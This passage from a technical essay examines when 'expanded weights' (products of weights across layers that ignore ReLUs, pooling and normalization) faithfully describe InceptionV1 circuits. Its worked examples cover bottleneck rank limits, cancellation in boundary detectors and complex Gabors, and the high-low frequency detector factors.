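The derivation only requires all paths to be on equally often. Intermediate neurons that fire independently and at equal rates guarantee this, but it can also hold when the neurons are dependent. For example, if they all always fired together, on a fraction $p$ of inputs, every path would be on for that fraction and the average gradient would be exactly $p$ times the expanded weight.

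Correcting for dependence requires measuring a joint rate for every path. With two intermediate layers, that is one rate for each pair of intermediate neurons connected by a weight. Conv2d1 and the 3×3 branch of mixed3a have 18,432 such pairs between them, and the rates may also differ with the relative positions of the two neurons. Each further layer multiplies the number of rates. Averaging the real network's gradient over the same images gives the same result without listing any paths, so there is little reason to correct path by path.

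### The same assumptions in the theory of training

Several years earlier, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) used a similar argument in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* to explain why training large networks from different starting points tends to give similarly good results. Training could in principle get stuck at a poor local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

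"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output. Each term is an input value multiplied by the weights along the path, and by 1 if every ReLU on the path is active or 0 if not. The paper then assumes that every path is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the input values. The output averaged over which paths are active is then $\rho$ times the output of the same network without ReLUs. After several more assumptions, the paper applies known results about spin glasses, which are models of magnets with irregularly aligned spins.

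They set the probability for whole paths, so they did not need to assume that the neurons on a path are independent, which the justification for expanded weights does assume. But they did need to assume that the indicators are unrelated to the input values, because they averaged the output, which contains those values. The average gradient contains no input values, so deriving it does not require this assumption.

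Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were possibly unrealistic, and Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous invited others to remove some of them in a follow-up paper, *Open Problem* (2015). *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), by other researchers, lists several of the approximations and states that they "are made for the sake of analysis and do not hold".

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) took up the open problem and dropped most of the seven assumptions. Kawaguchi first proved that, under mild conditions on the training data, a deep network without ReLUs has no poor local minima when trained on squared error. To extend the result to ReLU networks, Kawaguchi still had to assume that all paths are equally likely to be on, and that whether a path is on does not depend on the inputs or the weights. Under these two assumptions, averaging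 removes the ReLUs and leaves a linear network.

Kawaguchi called the second of these assumptions unrealistic, because a ReLU's gate depends on the input data, and conceded that the theory does not yet apply directly to practice. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2017) remarks that dropping some of the original assumptions basically leads back to the linear case. The work is relevant to expanded weights because it shows that, under these assumptions, nothing in the average depends on the network having ReLUs.

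*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which studies how much each part of an image affects a neuron, makes a related assumption. In analysing networks with random weights, it treats the gradients that reach a layer as independent of that layer's weights. The paper notes that this is correct for linear networks but generally not for non-linear ones.

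Choromanska and colleagues found some empirical support for their model. They trained 1,000 networks on small images of handwritten digits, and the final losses were distributed much like those of simulated spin glasses. But they didn't measure how often paths were on, and the networks had a single hidden layer, so the experiments could show little about gates in successive layers. A rough model of the gates may be good enough to predict the overall distribution of losses, but an expanded weight concerns a particular pair of neurons, and estimating it requires getting the relevant paths right.

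Random gates are realistic for dropout because the training method creates them. In the simplest form described in *Understanding Dropout*, dropout deletes each feature detector with a probability of 0.5 every time the network processes a training example. At prediction time, the network keeps every detector and uses halved weights to compensate, which is the same correction as giving a gate a slope of ½. This correction suits dropout because the deletions are random and independent of the image, whereas a ReLU's gate depends on what is in the image.

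### Whether the average is the right measure

Even when the expanded weight is exactly proportional to the average gradient, the average may hide a strong effect. Suppose P computes $\max(0,\,2A-1)$, Q computes $\max(0,\,3-2A)$, and C receives their sum. The expanded weight from A to C is 2 − 2 = 0. On three equally common inputs:

| Activation of A | P | Q | Input to C | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
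| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

P and Q each fire on two of the three inputs, and there is only one intermediate layer, so the first three premises hold well enough for the derivation. The average gradient is 0, which matches the expanded weight. But A strongly affects C at two of the three inputs, in opposite directions. Something similar happens with InceptionV1's boundary detectors, whose expanded weights from some earlier neurons are close to zero.

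The average also depends on which inputs it covers. A researcher may care only about inputs on which A is active. In the example, leaving out the first input raises the average gradient from 0 to 1. This happens because A excites P and inhibits Q, so P tends to be on and Q off when A is high. Neurons like the curve detectors are inactive at most positions, so an average over all positions mostly measures the effect of making an inactive neuron slightly active.

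The same dependence causes a problem when correcting for differences in scale by multiplying an expanded weight by the earlier neuron's typical activation. In the example, A's average activation is 4/3 and the average gradient is 0, so the estimated average contribution is 0. But multiplying activation by gradient on each input and then averaging gives (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2. The two results are guaranteed to match only if the gates are unrelated to A's activation, which is the extra assumption that Choromanska and colleagues needed.

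Gradients are also limited because they describe only small changes. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled down the pixel values of 30 ImageNet images and compared an Inception network's activations on the scaled and original images. In mixed5b, the deepest layer measured, the cosine distance was below 0.01 whenever the scale was above 0.6. Cosine distance compares the relative sizes of activations and ignores their overall size, so the last 40% of the pixels' intensity barely changed the pattern. The ordinary distance between the activations also levelled off as the scale approached 1. A feature may therefore have most of its effect at low intensity and almost no gradient at full intensity. The experiment varied whole images rather than single neurons, but it suggests that gradients measured on real images can understate influence, even when averaged.

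*Visualizing Weights* suggests looking instead at the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons. In the three-input example, this is 2, which reveals a connection that the expanded weight misses. The weights alone also limit the gradient, which must lie between the sum of the negative path products and the sum of the positive ones. If both sums are close to zero, the earlier neuron has little effect through these paths on any input. An expanded weight of zero may be due only to cancellation if both sums are large in magnitude. With thousands of paths, these limits are probably loose, since reaching the upper one would take an image that turned on every positive path and no negative ones.

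## Bottleneck layers and pooling

The most common use of expanded weights is to skip the bottleneck layer inside an Inception module. A path from mixed3a to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b crosses only one intermediate ReLU, in the bottleneck, so the expanded weight can be a poor guide to the average gradient only if the bottleneck neurons fire at different rates.

The circuits researchers skipped bottlenecks this way in their survey of the first five layers. They generally think of a bottleneck and the 5×5 convolution after it as one weight matrix split into two factors, despite the ReLU in between, and they draw the product. They also choose which connections to draw by kernel norm, starting with the largest, so for a neuron behind a bottleneck, the product affects both which connections appear in a diagram and how they look.

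### The rank of the combined weights

A bottleneck's kernels are 1×1, so the first step of each path has no offset. If $B[i,k]$ is the weight from earlier neuron $i$ to bottleneck neuron $k$, and $W$ holds the weights of the larger convolution, the expanded weight is

$$E[p,q,i,j] = \sum_k B[i,k]\,W[p,q,k,j].$$

Every expanded kernel into neuron $j$ is a weighted sum of the same few kernels, one for each bottleneck neuron. Suppose a bottleneck had a single neuron, which received weights of 2, −1 and 3 from neurons A, B and D and fed neuron C through the kernel (1, 2, 1). The expanded kernels to C would be (2, 4, 2), (−1, −2, −1) and (3, 6, 3), which all have the same shape, up to sign, whatever A, B and D detect.

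The general form of this limit concerns rank. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To turn the expanded weights into a matrix, give each earlier neuron a row and each combination of later neuron and offset a column. Every row is then a weighted sum of one row per bottleneck neuron, so the rank can't exceed the number of bottleneck neurons. The channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues published give these limits:

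| Branch | Earlier neurons | Bottleneck neurons (maximum rank) | Later neurons | Stored weights | Entries in the expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a, 3×3 | 192 | 96 | 128 | 129,024 | 221,184 |
| mixed3a, 5×5 | 192 | 16 | 32 | 15,872 | 153,600 |
| mixed3b, 3×3 | 256 | 128 | 192 | 253,952 | 442,368 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 | 256 | 32 | 96 | 84,992 | 614,400 |

The bottleneck limits the 5×5 branch of mixed3a to a rank of 16, when it could otherwise have a rank of 192. The branch's expanded weights have almost ten times as many entries as it has stored weights, so the entries can't vary independently. The 192 expanded kernels into each of its neurons are all weighted sums of the same 16 kernels. Two earlier neurons may therefore have similar kernels because few shapes were available, rather than because the network uses them for a similar purpose.

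The ReLU doesn't remove this limit. It comes after the 1×1 weights, so any change in the earlier activations that leaves all the bottleneck sums unchanged has no effect on the branch. In the example with one bottleneck neuron, raising A by 1 and B by 2 adds 2 − 2 = 0 to the sum, and C stays the same. At each position, the 192 activations entering mixed3a can change in at least 176 independent directions without affecting the 5×5 branch.

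On a particular image, the ReLU reduces the rank further. If only 4 of the 16 bottleneck neurons are on at some position, the gradient through that position has a rank of at most 4. Different neurons may be on at other positions, whereas the expanded weights always include all 16.

### Polysemantic bottleneck neurons

The main argument for skipping a bottleneck is that its neurons are often polysemantic. A layer of 16 neurons that carries information from 192 probably can't give each feature its own neuron. Szegedy and colleagues had a related concern about the network's design in 2014. They wrote that "compressed information is harder to model" and wanted to compress signals only where necessary.

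The product can also give a correct answer where looking at a single bottleneck neuron would be misleading. Suppose neuron A detects fur and neuron B detects yellow patches. Bottleneck neurons P and Q compute $\max(0,\,A+B)$ and $\max(0,\,B)$, and a later neuron C receives $P - Q$. P is polysemantic, and someone looking only at the strong weight from P to C might conclude that yellow excites C. The expanded weights to C are 1 from A and 1 − 1 = 0 from B. Activations from the previous layer are never negative, so C receives $(A+B)-B = A$, and yellow has no effect on it.

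Changing a few signs makes the product fail as an estimate of influence. If P computes $\max(0,\,A-B)$, Q computes $\max(0,\,B-A)$ and C receives $P+Q$, then C receives the absolute difference between A and B. With A at 5 and B at 2, C receives 3, and removing B would raise this to 5. Yet the expanded weights from A and B to C are both 1 − 1 = 0. No single weight matrix could compute an absolute difference, so this computation depends on the ReLUs.

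In the first version, P and Q have only positive incoming weights. Since their inputs can't be negative, neither neuron's sum ever falls below zero, and ignoring the ReLUs changes nothing. In the second version, each neuron has one positive and one negative incoming weight, so whether it fires depends on which input is larger. The signs of a bottleneck neuron's incoming weights and its bias give a first indication of whether its ReLU matters. A neuron with mixed signs may still be on for almost every image. A researcher could check this for the 5×5 branch of mixed3a by measuring just 16 firing rates.

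### Experiments with linear activations

The designers of the Inception networks considered whether a bottleneck needs a ReLU. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) describe the original bottlenecks, much as the circuits researchers later did, as a special case of factorizing a convolution. They expected neighbouring activations in a vision network to be highly correlated, so the network could compress them before combining them and lose little information.

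"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" mainly aimed to reduce the computation needed for large convolutions. Two 3×3 convolutions in sequence cover the same 5×5 window as a single 5×5 convolution, but they need 18 weights per pair of channels instead of 25, a saving of 28% if the number of channels stays the same. If the aim is only to factorize a linear operation, the obvious choice is to leave out the ReLU between the two layers. The pair would then be exactly equivalent to one 5×5 convolution, and its expanded weights would be exact.

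They tested this by training Inception models both ways. They plotted a comparison between a model with a linear layer followed by a ReLU layer and a model with ReLUs after both layers. The linear version levelled off at 76.2% top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's first choice is correct, while the version with two ReLUs reached 77.2%. They ran several such control experiments, and the linear version was always worse. They attribute the advantage of ReLUs to the wider range of functions the network can learn, especially with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. They report similar effects from linear activations in dimension reduction, which is what bottlenecks do in InceptionV1, but give no accuracies for that case.

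A difference of one percentage point, or 500 of the 50,000 validation images, is too large to attribute to the choice of images, since the standard error of each accuracy is only about 0.2 points. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap, but this is less likely because the linear version was less accurate every time. The ReLUs evidently contribute something that the linear layers could not replace, even after training. This fits the intentions of InceptionV1's designers, who called its bottlenecks "dual-purpose" because they apply a ReLU as well as reducing the number of channels.

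The experiment is weaker evidence about how wrong an expanded weight is. Each model learned its weights with its own activations in place, so the linear one could adapt to having no ReLU. An expanded weight removes the ReLU from a network that learned to use it, which could alter the later neurons substantially even though the two trained models differed by only one point of accuracy. The experiment shows that a network can classify images nearly as well with a linear layer in that position, but InceptionV1 may still have learned to depend heavily on its ReLUs.

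Accuracy is also weak evidence about individual connections. The advantage could come from a slight non-linearity in every bottleneck neuron, or from a few neurons that compute something like the absolute difference above. Most expanded weights would be roughly right in the first case, while in the second most would be very accurate and a few would be badly wrong. Szegedy and colleagues compared whole models, which they describe only as Inception models, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities for InceptionV1. A direct test would be to replace the ReLU of one InceptionV1 bottleneck with a linear function, without retraining, and measure how much each later neuron changes on real images.

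### Max pooling and its linear substitutes

Max pooling needs a different approximation because it has no gate to leave permanently on. Consider one neuron's activations in a 3×3 window:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 2\\ 0 & 3 & 8\\ 1 & 7 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

The maximum is 8 and the average is 27/9 = 3. The gradient of max pooling is 1 at the position of the 8 and 0 at the other eight positions. The gradient of average pooling is 1/9 everywhere. The two also respond differently to larger changes:

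| Change in the window | Change in the maximum | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the 8 to 9 | +1 | +1/9 |
| Raise the 7 to 8 | 0 | +1/9 |
| Raise the 7 to 11 | +3 | +4/9 |
| Set the 8 to 0 | −1 | −8/9 |

If the two largest activations in a max-pooling window are 8 and 7, setting the 8 to zero lowers the maximum by only 1, because the 7 becomes the new maximum. A linear estimate from the gradient would give a drop of 8. With max pooling, even the gradient on the exact image can therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of ablation.

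Average pooling is a reasonable linear substitute for max pooling if the largest activation is equally likely to be at any of the nine positions, because the average gradient of max pooling is then 1/9 at each position, the same as for average pooling. As with ReLUs, this holds for longer paths only if the position of the maximum is unrelated to the gates further along. That seems doubtful for a detector whose response depends on where an edge lies.

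Averaging also blurs the spatial pattern of an expanded kernel. In one dimension, suppose a later neuron C has the kernel (1, −1) on a pooled grid, and each pooled value covers three positions at a stride of 2. The first window covers positions 1 to 3 and the second covers positions 3 to 5. With average pooling, the expanded kernel from the original grid is

$$\left(\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ 0,\ -\tfrac13,\ -\tfrac13\right).$$

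A sharp contrast between two neighbours has become a gradual change across five positions. The middle entry is zero because position 3 is in both windows and its contributions cancel.

This kernel can give the wrong sign even when every activation is accurate. For the activations (3, 3, 0, 4, 0), it predicts an input to C of (3 + 3 − 4)/3, or about 0.7, because averaging lets the two 3s in the first window outweigh the single 4 in the second. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each window, 3 and 4, so C actually receives −1.

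The blurring may affect how expanded weights look over longer distances. According to *Visualizing Weights*, expanded weights across several layers typically have smooth spatial patterns that resemble electron orbitals, and it is unclear how to interpret them. Its example runs between conv2d1 and a neuron in mixed3b, so every path crosses the max pooling step before mixed3a. If average pooling replaces that step, it causes some of the smoothness. Comparing the pattern with one from a randomly weighted network that uses the same pooling would show how much the trained weights add.

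### The pooling branch

The circuits researchers draw a connection through an Inception module's pooling branch by copying its single 1×1 weight to all nine positions of the 3×3 pooling window. The resulting flat square correctly shows that the later neuron can respond to the earlier one anywhere in the window. Average pooling gives the same shape, but each entry here is nine times as large if the copies keep the weight's full value.

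The correct size depends on the other activations in the window. If all nine activations are 0, raising any one of them by 1 raises the maximum by 1, so the later neuron's input changes by the full weight. The copied weights predict this change correctly, while average pooling predicts a ninth of it. If all nine activations rise by 1 together, the maximum still rises by only 1, so average pooling predicts the correct change and the copied weights overstate it by a factor of nine. Real windows probably lie between these extremes, since many neurons are usually inactive but neighbouring activations tend to rise together.

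The choice between copied weights and average pooling doesn't affect the ranking of inputs to a single neuron in the pooling branch, because it scales them all equally. It matters when a researcher adds paths from different branches to reach a later layer. Suppose the paths through the pooling branch of mixed3a have a total weight product of 2 before accounting for the pooling window, and the kernel entries through the other branches sum to −6. The entries of the expanded kernel then sum to 9 × 2 − 6 = 12 with copied weights, but to 2 − 6 = −4 with average pooling.

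### The steps between conv2d2 and mixed3a

InceptionV1's second max pooling step lies between conv2d2 and mixed3a, but many published weight diagrams for mixed3a start at conv2d2 as if the two layers were adjacent. Szegedy and colleagues' table of layers shows no normalization between them. Lucid's list of layers for visualization also has only a pooling layer at that point, maxpool1, but the list may omit some steps, so Lucid's copy of the network could still have normalization there.

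The copy that has a normalization step after conv2d2 has another between the first pooling step and conv2d1. Both are local response normalizations, which divide each activation by a quantity that depends on the same neuron and the two on either side of it in the list of channels:

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(1 + \frac{0.0001}{5}\sum_{m=i-2}^{i+2} a_m^2\right)^{0.75}}.$$

The sum uses activations at a single image position, and the effect of the normalization depends strongly on their size. If all five activations are 10, the divisor is about 1.007 and the activations barely change. If all five are 100, the divisor is about 1.68 and each activation falls to about 59.

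At the higher level, the normalization also creates connections that no convolution weight represents. Raising one of the five activations from 100 to 101 raises its normalized value by only about 0.5 and lowers the normalized values of the others within reach by about 0.09 each. These neurons inhibit each other because they have nearby channel numbers, whether or not they detect related things. An expanded weight that ignores the normalization omits this inhibition.

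Normalization can also change which position max pooling selects. Suppose a conv2d2 neuron has an activation of 100 at one position, where its four neighbours in the channel list are also at 100, and an activation of 80 at another, where those neighbours are at 0. The normalized values are 59 and 73, so max pooling selects the second position instead of the first.

The captions in *Visualizing Weights* describe weights between conv2d2 and neurons in mixed3a or mixed3b, but name only those layers. For a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, such a diagram can combine three approximations: one for the normalization (if there is one), one for the pooling and one for the bottleneck's ReLU.

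A researcher can avoid two of them by starting from the pooled activations, which are the input to mixed3a, instead of conv2d2 itself. The bottleneck's ReLU is then the only intermediate step to approximate. The expanded kernel also stays at 5×5 on the pooled grid, whereas extending it back through the pooling would widen it to 11×11 on conv2d2's grid. Starting from the pooled activations loses some spatial detail, because a pooled activation doesn't show where in its 3×3 window the conv2d2 neuron fired.

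## What expanded weights showed and missed in InceptionV1

In *Visualizing Weights*, expanded weights made one neuron easier to understand but hid a strong connection to another. Both neurons are in mixed3b, and both sets of expanded weights start two layers back, in conv2d2. The main difference is whether the paths to the neuron have the same sign.

### A search for the absence of colour

Neuron 208 of mixed3b detects black and white at the centre of its window. Its strongest inputs from mixed3a are several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Their kernels show where each one excites or inhibits neuron 208, but a reader still has to work out their combined effect. The expanded weights from conv2d2 make it clear that the neuron detects the absence of colour at the centre.

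A black-and-white detector gets most of its large weights from colour detectors, and almost all of these weights are negative, so it fires if none of the colours is present. Suppose a red detector with activation $R$ inhibits two such neurons, P and Q, which compute $\max(0,\,4-R)$ and $\max(0,\,2-R)$, and a later neuron C receives $P+Q$. The expanded weight from the red detector to C is −1 − 1 = −2.

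| Activation of the red detector | Input to C | Gradient | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Red never excites C, so the expanded weight has the right sign, but it exaggerates the effect of strong red because P and Q cannot fall below zero. The same is true whenever all the paths between two neurons have the same sign. The thousands of paths into neuron 208 surely don't all have the same sign, but its main inputs are similar enough that their contributions should mostly add rather than cancel.

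The example is fairly demanding. If the neurons are numbered branch by branch in the usual order, neuron 208 is in the 3×3 branch of mixed3b, and every path to it from conv2d2 crosses a max pooling step, a ReLU in mixed3a and the ReLU of a mixed3b bottleneck. Many paths also cross a bottleneck in mixed3a.

InceptionV1 also has a normalization step. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared a PyTorch copy of the network with the original TensorFlow model that the circuits researchers had studied. A slight difference in the copy's local response normalization significantly changed the model's behaviour. A researcher could check the reading of neuron 208 by showing the network grey and coloured patches at the centre of the neuron's window.

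### Two factors behind the high-low frequency detectors

Expanded weights also helped explain an unexpected family of neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. For example, one fires for the tiny feathers of a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background. Frequency means how rapidly brightness changes across the image, so fine texture has a high frequency.

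Most of the strong kernels from conv2d2 to mixed3a 110, one of these detectors, are of two kinds. Some conv2d2 neurons excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, while others do the opposite. The researchers found the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons behind the other detectors, with the kernels arranged for different orientations.

To check this grouping, they used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large array of weights with a few components. With two components, the approximation is

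$$E[p,q,i,j] \approx c^{H}_i\,s^{H}_j[p,q] + c^{L}_i\,s^{L}_j[p,q].$$

The nonnegative numbers $c^H_i$ and $c^L_i$ measure how much conv2d2 neuron $i$ belongs to each component. The small grids $s^H_j$ and $s^L_j$ are the kernels from the components to detector $j$, and their entries can be positive or negative. For example, if a neuron has $c^H = 0.9$ and $c^L = 0$, and the kernel from the first component to some detector is (1, 0, −1), the neuron's kernel to that detector is approximately (0.9, 0, −0.9).

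The published factorization covers the 6 × 192 = 1,152 kernels between six detectors and the 192 neurons in conv2d2. It replaces them with two components, which have a total of 12 kernels and 384 membership weights.

Feature visualization showed a generic high-frequency pattern for one component, which the researchers call the HF-factor, and a low-frequency pattern for the other, the LF-factor. The five largest membership weights are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55 for the HF-factor, and 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34 for the LF-factor, so each factor combines several neurons. The two factors have nearly opposite kernels, so where one excites a detector, the other inhibits it. A factorization that started one layer earlier, at conv2d1, gave two similar factors.

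Both factors have a simple interpretation, and the same two serve detectors of every orientation. This is more informative than finding two factors, because a factorization with two components always returns two. To test the interpretation, the researchers measured how strongly the factors responded to artificial images with a single frequency. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. This test runs the real network as far as conv2d2, so it doesn't depend on ignoring any ReLUs between conv2d2 and mixed3a.

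Another concern is that the expanded weights pass through a bottleneck, so they are already a product of two smaller arrays, much like the factorization. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that this may partly explain why the factors are so clear in InceptionV1. But the bottleneck has 96 neurons, so it could carry many more than two factors. The researchers also found similar factors in other networks, including some without this bottleneck.

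The two factors do not explain everything. The expanded weights from conv2d2 neuron 181 to mixed3a 70, a high-low frequency detector, follow the pattern of the HF-factor, perhaps because neuron 181 responds more strongly to high frequencies in general. This is surprising because neuron 181 detects contrasts between textures, so it might be expected to excite the detector along the boundary between the two sides.

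The article calls removing the non-linear steps "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". It recommends using expanded weights to estimate what would have happened downstream if the neurons in between had fired. This is reasonable for a single high-low frequency detector, but it can fail for a neuron that combines several such detectors, because the neurons in between may never fire together.

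### A strong influence that cancels

Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects. High-low frequency detectors excite it if they respond to a change across a vertical line, whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. This makes sense for a boundary detector, since an object can be on either side of an edge, but it also makes the expanded weights misleading.

*Visualizing Weights* uses conv2d2 89 as its example. This neuron strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but its influence nearly vanishes in the expanded weights to neuron 345 itself. In a simplified version with one position on each side of the boundary, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be a high-frequency neuron's activations on the left and right. Detectors L and R compute $\max(0,\,h_1-h_2)$ and $\max(0,\,h_2-h_1)$, and the boundary detector receives their sum. That sum is the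 absolute difference from the bottleneck example, but here both activations belong to the same earlier neuron.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | L | R | Input to the boundary detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kernel through L is (1, −1) and the kernel through R is (−1, 1), so the expanded kernel is (0, 0). This suggests that the neuron has no effect on the boundary detector, even though it raises the detector's input to 5 in two of the four cases.

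Writing $x$ for the difference $h_1-h_2$ reduces the example to one variable:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

The two paths have products of 1 and −1, so the expanded weight is 0, but the gradient is 1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative.

Low-frequency neurons lose their influence in the same way, because their kernels to L and R are also opposite. Someone who looked only at expanded weights from conv2d2 might therefore conclude that neuron 345 doesn't use texture and relies entirely on other inputs, such as edges.

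The two kernels cancel exactly only if they line up. If the detectors feeding the boundary neuron were one position apart, their kernels would add up to (1, −1, 0) + (0, −1, 1) = (1, −2, 1). The result resembles a detector for a smooth strip with texture on both sides, which is not what the neuron detects. Partial cancellation can be more misleading than complete cancellation because it leaves a pattern that looks meaningful.

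The problem affects the main use of high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the neurons of mixed3b by the size of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top 20 take part in boundary detection. The article shows four object boundary detectors (mixed3b 345, 376, 368 and 151). Each has similar weights from high-low frequency detectors facing opposite ways, which makes the opposite kernels cancel.

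Factorizing the weights from mixed3a to a boundary detector doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the basic method puts detectors of both directions into the same component, which makes that component hard to analyse.

### When the average gradient is also zero

Correcting an expanded weight for unequal firing rates helps only if the rates differ. In the example, the corrected weight is

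$$P(x>0) - P(x<0),$$

which is also the average gradient. It is 0 if the fine texture is on the left as often as on the right. Photographs probably come close to this for vertical boundaries, since there is little reason for objects in focus to favour one side. The correction would then leave the weight at zero.

Horizontal boundaries may be less balanced, because grass or gravel tends to be below a smooth sky. Suppose texture is below a boundary at 30% of positions and above it at 20%, with no difference at the other 50%. The gradient with respect to the difference has a size of 1 at half of all positions, so its average size is 0.5. But opposite signs partly cancel, so the average gradient has a size of only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The correction therefore shows the connection but understates its strength by a factor of five.

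If the distribution of $x$ is symmetric around zero, the straight line that best fits $|x|$ is flat. Any method that summarizes the connection with a single linear weight will therefore miss it, whether or not the method uses gradients. To detect the connection, a researcher has to look at individual images or measure the size of the effect without letting opposite signs cancel.

### Complex Gabors and other combined cases

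The same cancellation probably occurs much closer to the input. Most neurons in conv2d0 are colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which detect edges with a small pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. The Gabor filters usually come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so one responds to a dark-to-light edge and the other to a light-to-dark edge. Some neurons in conv2d1, called complex Gabors, receive excitation from both filters in a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker.

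Expanded weights can misdescribe a complex Gabor, though this is deduced from the wiring rather than measured. Suppose the neuron receives weights of 1 and 0.8 from two filters with opposite pixel weights, $f$ and $-f$. Ignoring the pooling between the layers, its expanded weights from the pixels are $f - 0.8f = 0.2f$. If an edge gives the first filter a sum of 10, the neuron receives 10, and if the edge is reversed, it receives 8. The expanded weights predict 2 and −2, which makes the neuron look like a weak, ordinary edge detector that reversed edges inhibit.

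These products fail only if they start before conv2d1. Expanded weights from conv2d1 to a later layer start from the complex Gabor's activation, which already doesn't depend on which side is darker. So the choice of starting layer can matter more than the number of layers in the product.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares its findings on InceptionV1 with a close parallel in neuroscience, the classical energy model of cells in the visual cortex. A cell in this model adds up the squared outputs of a few filters that share an orientation but differ in phase, meaning the position of their stripes. It can therefore respond to an edge without being sensitive to the edge's exact position. Squaring has the same effect on a linear summary as taking an absolute value, because the gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, which averages to zero when $x$ is symmetric around zero.

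Cancellation may also affect more complex detectors. Olah and colleagues describe a pattern they call "unioning over cases", in which the network detects two cases separately and then responds to either. In their example, one pathway detects dog heads facing left and another detects dog heads facing right. Each pathway tends to inhibit the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

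Suppose a feature of left-facing heads excites the left pathway with a weight of 3 and inhibits the right pathway with a weight of −2. Both pathways excite a general head detector with a weight of 1, so the expanded weight from the feature to the detector is 3 − 2 = 1. But if the right pathway is already off when a dog faces left, inhibiting it further changes nothing, and the actual gradient is 3. Expanded weights may therefore understate the evidence for each orientation.

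*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This editing experiment confirms that the separate pathways matter, since it shows that the network depends on a neuron that responds to only one of the cases. It doesn't measure how far the expanded weights cancel.

### Smooth patterns across several layers

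The smooth patterns in expanded weights over longer distances are harder to interpret. In the example between conv2d1 and mixed3b 268, they consist of regions of positive and negative weight, which *Visualizing Weights* describes as suggestive of a rich spatial structure.

Repeated convolution can produce such regions from very simple kernels. Combining (1, −1), which compares two neighbours, with the blurring kernel (1, 2, 1) gives (1, 1, −1, −1). Blurring again gives

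$$(1,\ 3,\ 2,\ -2,\ -3,\ -1),$$

which has one smooth positive lobe and one smooth negative lobe. Starting from (1, −2, 1) and blurring twice gives (1, 2, −1, −4, −1, 2, 1), with three lobes. No single layer contains the large pattern, and the layers don't need to be coordinated in any special way to produce it.

Convolving kernels together blurs the result only if the kernels themselves blur. If all the weights are random and independent, with an average of zero, then neighbouring entries in the expanded kernel are uncorrelated, because each entry is a sum of products of weights and no two entries contain the same product. The expanded kernel then looks like noise that tends to fade towards the edges.

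Average pooling would add some smoothness even with random weights, because neighbouring positions always share a window. In one dimension, with random weights in the layers after the pooling, the correlation between neighbouring entries is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7. Extending the product back through a random 3-wide kernel in conv2d2 lowers this correlation only slightly. Entries three or more positions apart are uncorrelated.

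An expanded kernel from conv2d1 to the 3×3 branch of mixed3b can be 17 positions wide. If neuron 268 is in that branch, pooling could explain why adjacent entries are similar, but lobes that extend much further than three positions would have to come from the trained weights.

The trained weights could create the broad lobes in two ways. Each layer's kernels might already be smooth, so that combining almost any of them would give broad lobes. Or training might have matched particular kernels across layers to build a larger pattern. A researcher could distinguish between these by keeping every kernel intact but shuffling which pairs of neurons the kernels connect. If lobes of similar size remained, they would be weak evidence about neuron 268 in particular.

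### Evidence from outside the expanded weights

Much of the best evidence about these circuits comes from running the real network. To test the high-low frequency detectors, the researchers made images with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, then varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees. These results support the labels on which the interpretation of neuron 345 depends.

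The curve detectors were tested more extensively. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, by whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing mixed3b 379's activations. *Curve Detectors* reports that his groups separated clearly by activation, and that some simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. However, barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A neuron's label can therefore be broadly right and still fail to predict its response to a particular image.

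Tests like these show what a neuron responds to, but not whether researchers have understood the weights that make it do so. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding by building their own curve detectors. They worked out an algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and used its main ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand.

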